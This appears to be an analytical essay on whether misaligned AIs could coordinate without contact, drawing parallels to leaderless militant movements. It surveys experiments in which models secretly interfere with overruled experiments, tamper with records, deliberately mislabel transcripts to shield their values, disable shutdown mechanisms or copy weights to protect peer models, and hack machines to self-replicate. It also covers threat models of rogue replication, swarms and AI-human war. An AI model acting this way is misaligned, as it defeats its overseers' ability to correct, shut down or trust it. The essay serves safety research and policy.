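The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this evaluation. That is progress, but a model can score well simply because it was trained on similar dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way, but still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5, in situations very different from that training.

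In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures. In one scenario, a manager had overruled an AI research agent's objections to an experiment, which the agent thought would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. The researchers ran twelve models from six developers 20 times each, and every model interfered without permission at least twice.

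The models differed in whether they hid what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, interfered secretly once. The other ten models, in 200 runs combined, told the team whenever they interfered. Models from rival developers thus tended to act in similar ways, but most of them left the people in charge able to correct the problem.

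The models acted much less alike when a fictional company founder asked for help covering up a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

Models from one developer resembled each other much more closely in a third experiment. The researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The correct answer was "non-compliant". But the researchers warned in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

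Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, while models from four other developers did so in 1% to 14%. When the warning applied to the opposite label, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same.

Of these experiments, this one most closely matches Beam's premise. Without any contact, several models bent the same rule in the same direction, apparently to protect behaviour they valued. The gap between developers' models may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and did not search equally hard for values that other developers' models might protect.

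The pattern was also fragile, as a stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 86% to 7%. Most of its other answers contained no valid label, usually because it refused to give one. A refusal is much less dangerous than a wrong label, because the people running the system can see it.

### When likeness gets in the way

AI systems can act alike without working together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. The agents ran on the same model and could not exchange messages, but in one version of the experiment they saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round.

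In each of 12 groups of 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, every agent first chose A. The ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. When the agents could not see the request counts, most of those rejected tried A again, and the group finished sooner. Seeing the counts had made the agents move together, which slowed them down.

In another version, server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had only the ordinary rules never tried A. When the researchers showed them a record of one successful request to A, they all chose it. Sending all nine remaining jobs to A completed only six, although the two servers together had room for eight.

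One visible success led a whole inactive group to act, which resembles both Christiano's cascade and the way Beam hoped militants would follow an example. But trying a server is harmless and obviously useful, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models would copy an act they recognised as wrong.

The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. With two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out across the servers and completed more jobs than groups whose members shared one number. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so someone testing these agents one at a time could easily miss the difference. With the twenty AIs, too, the average stays the same and only the link between them changes.

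Being alike helps AIs when a task requires many of them to do the same thing, but it hurts when they have to divide the work, because having the same weights doesn't give identical agents a way to decide which of them does what.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found the same weakness in a more realistic setting. Between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted jobs done from a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. Either one coordinating agent served everybody, or each researcher had a separate agent. The results are percentages of the best achievable value:

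| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Even when agents could talk to each other, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Being unable to send messages hurt agents much less in a simulated medical clinic, where they had to find urgent appointments for patients in a full calendar. For four of the five models, agents without a message channel did at least as well as those with one. With Opus 5, agents without one succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% for those that could send messages. But all the agents could see the shared calendar and patient notes, so they could respond to what others had done without messages. Cutting off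 messages may therefore do little to prevent coordination if AIs work on the same files.

In another setting, four agents competed to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Teams with a leader and a written order of priorities achieved 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. A short list was enough to replace the leader here, as Beam hoped a doctrine could replace a commander. But the list came from a release manager who already knew what mattered most, and misaligned AIs without contact would have to arrive at the same list separately.

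All these agents served different users with competing requests. AIs with a common aim might coordinate better, so the low scores for silent teams probably overstate the difficulty such AIs would face. On the other hand, nobody was trying to stop these agents. The results also give some support to the view that AIs with different aims will obstruct each other. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, although Opus 5 agents never did.

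### Whether models take each other's side

Members of a leaderless movement regard each other as allies even if they never meet. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models acted, without being told to, to protect another model from shutdown. In these experiments, a model had to evaluate another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, and doing the job honestly would have led to the other model's shutdown. The model knew about the other one only through records of their past work together.

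Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records described good cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

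Loyalty of this kind would undermine the main safeguard in Christiano's scenario, where AIs behave because other AIs would stop them. But *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, gives a reason to doubt that loyalty is the explanation. The four models that were also tested with a human employee facing dismissal protected the employee about as much as they protected an AI facing shutdown.

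The models did not single out other AIs for protection, which makes a conspiracy of AIs against people seem less likely. But a model that inflates scores out of sympathy is still as unreliable a monitor of other models as one that does so out of loyalty.

The exact rates may also be unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash's results in the replication differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they ran it again.

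Nobody knows what causes the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, who led the original study on protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis, so this explanation does not seem to cover her results. Her team's other possible explanations include role-playing and patterns in the training data.

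### Training texts as pamphlets

Leaderless movements spread their ideas through essays, leaflets and manifestos. AI models learn from text that includes novels about murderous machines and research papers about models that deceive their developers. If models learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave, the texts could influence separate models much as a pamphlet influences readers who never meet.

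*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four small models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents about AIs that behaved badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training data. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 situations, only some of which the added documents covered.

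| What the model had read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful documents had a surprisingly weak effect, raising the rate by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all in the others. A model that picked answers at random would also score 50%, so 51% is not evidence of a preference for misbehaviour. The improvement from good examples is much too large for random answering to explain, and it extended to situations that the documents had not covered.

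Some of the effect survived later training meant to make the models helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though adding documents about misaligned AIs only late in training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to advanced agents.

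Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail similarly. They think Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chat conversations, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on expectations about AI from its earlier training, probably drawn from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when it played an AI that was not called Claude.

The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If other developers' safety training had similar gaps, their models may have fallen back on the same fiction, which would help explain why they blackmailed independently. This is an inference, because the researchers studied only Claude.

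The comparison with pamphlets also has limits. People who read Beam's essay had usually sought out such material, and they could put it down or disagree with it. A training text can influence every copy of a model at once, including copies that nobody would have thought of as recruits. But a developer can add better examples before training the next model, while a government cannot rewrite what extremists read.

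Removing the bad material seems less effective than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents about aligned AIs often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered training text contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

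## Infiltrating, shutting down and bargaining with AIs that have no common command

If training fails to remove a misaligned tendency from AIs, people could still use impostors to learn what the AIs are planning, shut them down or offer them terms. States have tried all three methods against violent movements, and the methods work less well when a movement has no command. The same may not be true of AIs, because many of them are copies of each other and most run on computers that somebody else controls.

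### Posing as an AI

Misaligned AIs that wanted to work together would have to find each other and decide whom to trust. Sceptics about AI takeover argue that people could exploit nearly every suggested way of doing this. If AIs contact each other by email, a person can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan, and the AIs' overseers can read the messages. If AIs earn trust by inspecting each other's inner workings, developers could use the same techniques to inspect them. On this view, AIs that people cannot understand would also struggle to trust each other.

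A developer has the weights, so it can use another copy of the model, rather than a person, as the impostor who joins the conversation. Similarly, Jacob Ferguson could record his fellow arsonists because he was one of them. But a copy might side with the AIs it was supposed to expose, which is a real concern given the experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown.

The objection seems strongest for AIs from different companies, which have different weights and little reason to trust each other. It is weaker if developers' tools for examining models are poor, because two copies of the same model might then understand each other better than any person understands them. Somebody also has to recognise what the messages mean, and OpenAI failed to do this in time with its agents' message board.

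### When one capture exposes the rest

AIs that never communicate have no group for an impostor to join. An undercover copy could still offer to help one of them, but an AI that wants no help can ignore the offer, just as a lone attacker can ignore an undercover agent's.

Investigators would therefore have to start from an AI they had already caught. Catching a human loner usually doesn't help them find others, but a captured copy has the same weights as the other copies, and researchers can run it thousands of times to learn what triggers its behaviour. If this always showed them how to find the rest, twenty isolated copies, each with a 5% risk of discovery, would have a 36% chance of survival, the same as the organised group.

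It will not always work. Suppose each discovery has a chance *g* of exposing every other copy. With *n* copies and the same 5% risk, a given copy stays free with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.05*g*)^(*n* − 1).

| Chance that a discovery exposes every copy | Chance of staying free, 20 copies | Chance of staying free, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 94% | 58% |
| 10% | 86% | 0.6% |
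| 100% | 36% | Practically zero |

Human strangers are close to the first row, where adding more people doesn't endanger the others. Copies become more vulnerable as their numbers grow, even if discovering one only occasionally exposes the others. The table probably exaggerates this effect because it treats each discovery as an independent chance to expose the others. If the first captured copy reveals nothing that identifies the others, the second may not either. AIs from rival developers would be more like human strangers, as would copies that misbehave only because of something unusual in their surroundings.

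### Stopping every instance at once

A developer can stop every instance of a model on its servers with a single decision, or replace them all with a retrained version, even if nobody knows which ones were misbehaving. Garfinkel wrote that a leaderless movement has no off switch. A government could do the equivalent only by detaining everyone who shared a militant's outlook.

The developer can shut these AIs down without finding a leader, so having none does not protect them. They are safe only while the developer is unaware of the problem or reluctant to act. Stopping a model cuts off every customer who relies on it, so a developer that suspects only a handful of instances may well wait for better evidence. The developer can also stop only its own models, and it cannot recall copies of published weights that other people have downloaded.

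### Copies that run elsewhere

In 2024, METR described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which AIs acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. People would then have to find the copies one by one.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether models could do the copying. The researchers told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Their reported success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The last column includes those runs.

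| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

These models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with published weights. They did not copy themselves, because their own weights stay on the companies' servers. To escape, they would also have had to steal those weights, which the experiment did not test.

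That obstacle doesn't apply to models with published weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller relative, copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In another test, it spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it after the third copy.

Real machines would be harder to take over. Every target in the experiment had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the models didn't have to work out which machine to attack. A copy also needs a machine with powerful graphics chips, and Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. However, developers have released more capable models since these tests.

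The models were also following instructions, so the experiment measured whether they could copy themselves, not whether they would try without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 AISI report that found no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI likewise moved it to a category that does not hold up releases. The companies may think their other thresholds cover the danger, but the timing looks odd given how quickly the success rates rose.

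### How one AI becomes many

Unlike a human loner, a lone AI could become a large group by copying itself. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapted a model of animal populations to work out when this would happen. If *N* AIs each try to create more without helping each other, their number changes by an average of *N*(*κq* − *μ*) per round. Here *q* is the chance that one AI's attempt succeeds, *κ* is the average number of AIs that a success adds, and *μ* is the share of existing AIs lost in each round.

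Suppose each AI makes one attempt per round, each success adds one AI, and people shut down 20% of the AIs every round. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the population shrinks by about 10% a round, whether it started with 20 AIs or 20,000. If the chance is 30%, the population grows by about 10% a round, and one AI becomes 1,000 after roughly 70 rounds.

If a round lasts an hour, that takes about three days. Air and colleagues found that making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the calculation describes an average, and a single AI could easily lose its machine before it made its first copy. A growing population would also eventually run out of suitable machines.

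Collaboration changes the result because a larger group can divide up the work and is more likely to succeed. In an illustration by Crawley and Tanaka, which uses invented numbers, a group of 16 has a 10% chance of success, it needs a 20% chance to grow, and each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. A group of 16 then dies out, but a group of more than about 463 keeps growing, even though its individual AIs are no more capable. A developer that tested only small groups would miss the danger. Nobody has measured whether real AIs have such a threshold, or where it lies.

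The model suggests that isolation makes a population of AIs weaker but sometimes harder to eliminate. Isolated AIs that lack the skill to spread alone will die out however many there are, but if each can spread alone, a single survivor may be enough to rebuild the population. A group that relies on collaboration is easier to eliminate because people only have to reduce it below the threshold. In the illustration, cutting it from 1,000 to 400 would be enough.

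This is an inference from a deliberately simple model, which assumes that large groups lose members at the same rate as small ones. The human cases, however, suggest that organised groups are easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka recognise that larger populations may run a greater risk of detection, which would favour isolation.

### Drastic ways to stop a spreading AI

If copies of an AI had spread around the world, governments might consider measures that also did enormous damage to people. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. Vermeer considered only an AI that threatened a catastrophe, and found none of the three reliable.

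The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment would survive. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would require the cooperation of many organisations in many countries, and a capable AI might still find ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would have to remove it by other means and organise that without the internet.

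A shutdown is meant to stop an AI's copies from spreading and from coordinating with each other. If the copies never coordinated, a shutdown can only stop them from spreading. Governments would therefore accept the same drawbacks for a smaller benefit, though a shutdown could still be worthwhile if the copies were multiplying quickly.

Vermeer's third option is to build AIs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These would do less damage than the other two options, and they could have whole data centres to themselves while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But they don't exist yet, and an AI with enough freedom to win might itself be hard to control. This option also conflicts with switching off every AI in an emergency, because that would disable the ones that could help with the search.

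Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that countries should agree on a joint response before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Matching the response to the incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies incidents in which AIs operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Among incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, it mainly distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which AIs deliberately work against human control.

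For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut systems off automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against a deliberate opponent, authorities should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Typical measures |
|---|---|
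| 0 | Local action, up to shutting down one data centre |
| 1 | Wider restrictions on networks and computing |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, with likely harm to billions of people |

Many circuit breakers work by cutting the links between systems, so they would not stop misaligned AIs that act alike without contact. A switch that stops the model itself would still work where the model runs on its developer's servers.

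The nearest category is what Gruetzemacher calls an "ARA swarm", a large number of fairly unsophisticated AIs that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices. Together they are hard to eradicate, even though none is formidable alone. Class 1 measures may fail against them, since authorities can close a data centre much more easily than they can search millions of home computers.

Stopping the spread would not end the threat either. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could survive on scattered devices and restart when people lifted the restrictions. To rule out a restart, authorities might have to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. No isolated copy would have a list of the others like the one on the Shining Path leader's computer, though it might know where it had put any copies it made itself.

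Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use the more damaging measures only when an incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. This is sensible, but scattered AIs could cause a lot of harm without reaching the threshold if each incident seemed unrelated, as the Family's arsons did until the FBI merged its investigations. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, which will probably be the hardest parts of dealing with AIs that have no contact with each other.

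### A model of war between AIs and humans

War is so destructive that even enemies usually do better by making a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of bargaining to ask whether AIs and humans would make one. Two sides compete for a pot of resources. A war destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AIs' chance of winning is *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is always better for both.

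For example, suppose the AIs have a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot. War is then worth 24% of the original pot to the AIs and 56% to humanity. Both sides gain from any deal that gives the AIs between 24% and 44%.

Goldstein argues that AIs and humans might still fail to reach such a deal, partly because they could disagree about who would win. If the AIs put their own chance of winning at 60% and humans put it at 10%, the AIs will demand at least 48% of what is at stake and humans at least 72%, which adds up to 120%. Disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this before. People who think of AIs as tools may not believe they can lose to them.

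Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal as the odds change. If the AIs' chance of winning later rises from 30% to 70%, the least they will accept rises from 24% to 56%. Humans who expect this have a reason to fight early, and AIs who expect humans to fight early have a reason to strike first. Some concessions themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes less able to resist if humans break the rest of the agreement.

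A war between AIs and humans might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on focal points, obvious stopping places both sides can recognise without negotiating, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits tend to hold when each side has something similar to lose. Armies spare the other side's civilians partly to protect their own, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory.

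### Who could make peace for the AIs

Goldstein does not think AIs would need a government to go to war. Some could fight a guerrilla war with little coordination, especially in a country with a weak government. Goldstein expects the analysis to apply equally to one superintelligent AI, a swarm of identical AIs or an alliance of different ones.

That seems right about the causes of war but incomplete about the terms of peace. The model has two sides, each able to accept an offer and keep to it. Scattered AIs cannot do this collectively. Even if they and humans agreed about the odds and trusted each other, no AI could accept an offer for the rest, just as nobody could have signed a ceasefire for the Earth Liberation Front.

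Two of Goldstein's suggestions for preventing war would have opposite effects on whether AIs have a common command. One is to build AIs with a wide range of designs, which would make it harder for them to act together and would tend to keep them leaderless. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. Another suggestion is to create a democratic state for AIs, perhaps with its own territory. This would give humans someone to negotiate with, but it would also give the AIs a command. The Provisional IRA's leaders could deliver a ceasefire because they controlled their members, and that same control had let them run a war.

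### Deals with individual AIs

Some AI safety researchers have proposed bargaining with misaligned models individually. A developer might promise a model something it values if it reveals its aims or cooperates with an investigation. Peter Salib and Goldstein make the broader proposal of giving AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, which Goldstein thinks would make peace more valuable to both sides. Such rights would suit isolated AIs because each could make its own contracts without a representative.

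A deal with one AI should also require humanity to give up little. If the AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity in a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, fighting is worth only 0.8% of those resources to it. It may also be in a hurry, because even if AIs in general are getting stronger, any particular model can expect its developer to replace it. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI in this position may take large risks, but it might also accept a modest offer if it believed the offer would be honored.

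A misaligned model would have good reason to distrust a developer's offer of a deal in return for a confession. The developer controls what the model sees, so the model cannot easily tell a real offer from a test. The model also cannot punish the developer for retraining it after it confesses. A human informant at least has a lawyer, and a court that can hold prosecutors to a plea deal.

Infiltration makes bargaining harder. If developers pose as friendly AIs to catch misaligned ones, later models may learn about it from their training data and distrust every offer. A developer could reserve one channel for genuine offers, never use it in tests and publish a record of the promises it has kept. The developer would give up some opportunities for deception, and the models would still have to believe the record.

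Whether separate deals would be enough depends on how many AIs it takes to do serious harm. Suppose a developer makes a separate offer to each of twenty AIs, and each has a 90% chance of accepting. The table shows the chance that too many refuse.

| How the AIs respond | At least one refuses | At least ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | About 1 in 140,000 |
| All in the same way | 10% | 10% |

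In a simple example, twenty AIs are each offered a deal, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If a single AI could cause a catastrophe, deals with unrelated AIs would probably fail, because at least one would probably refuse. People would be better off dealing with identical copies, which would all give the same answer. If a catastrophe required ten AIs, deals with unrelated AIs would almost certainly be enough to prevent it, while identical copies would still leave a 10% chance that all twenty refused.

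Copying also makes bargaining harder, because a promise by one instance does not bind another, even if they have the same weights. An AI that accepted a deal might have copies elsewhere that had never heard of it. If developers paid for each surrender, an AI could make more copies to collect more payments. A public offer, like Peru's amnesty for members of Shining Path, might reach copies that nobody had found, but those copies would risk the most by coming forward.

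But a deal with one copy could be worth far more than a deal with a human loner. A copy that explained what had set it off might help the developer find or retrain all the others. The developer would then need only one of the twenty to accept. If each had a 10% chance of accepting and they decided independently, the chance that at least one accepted would be 88%. If they all decided alike, it would be only 10%. The developer would still have to check the explanation, since a false one could protect the other copies.
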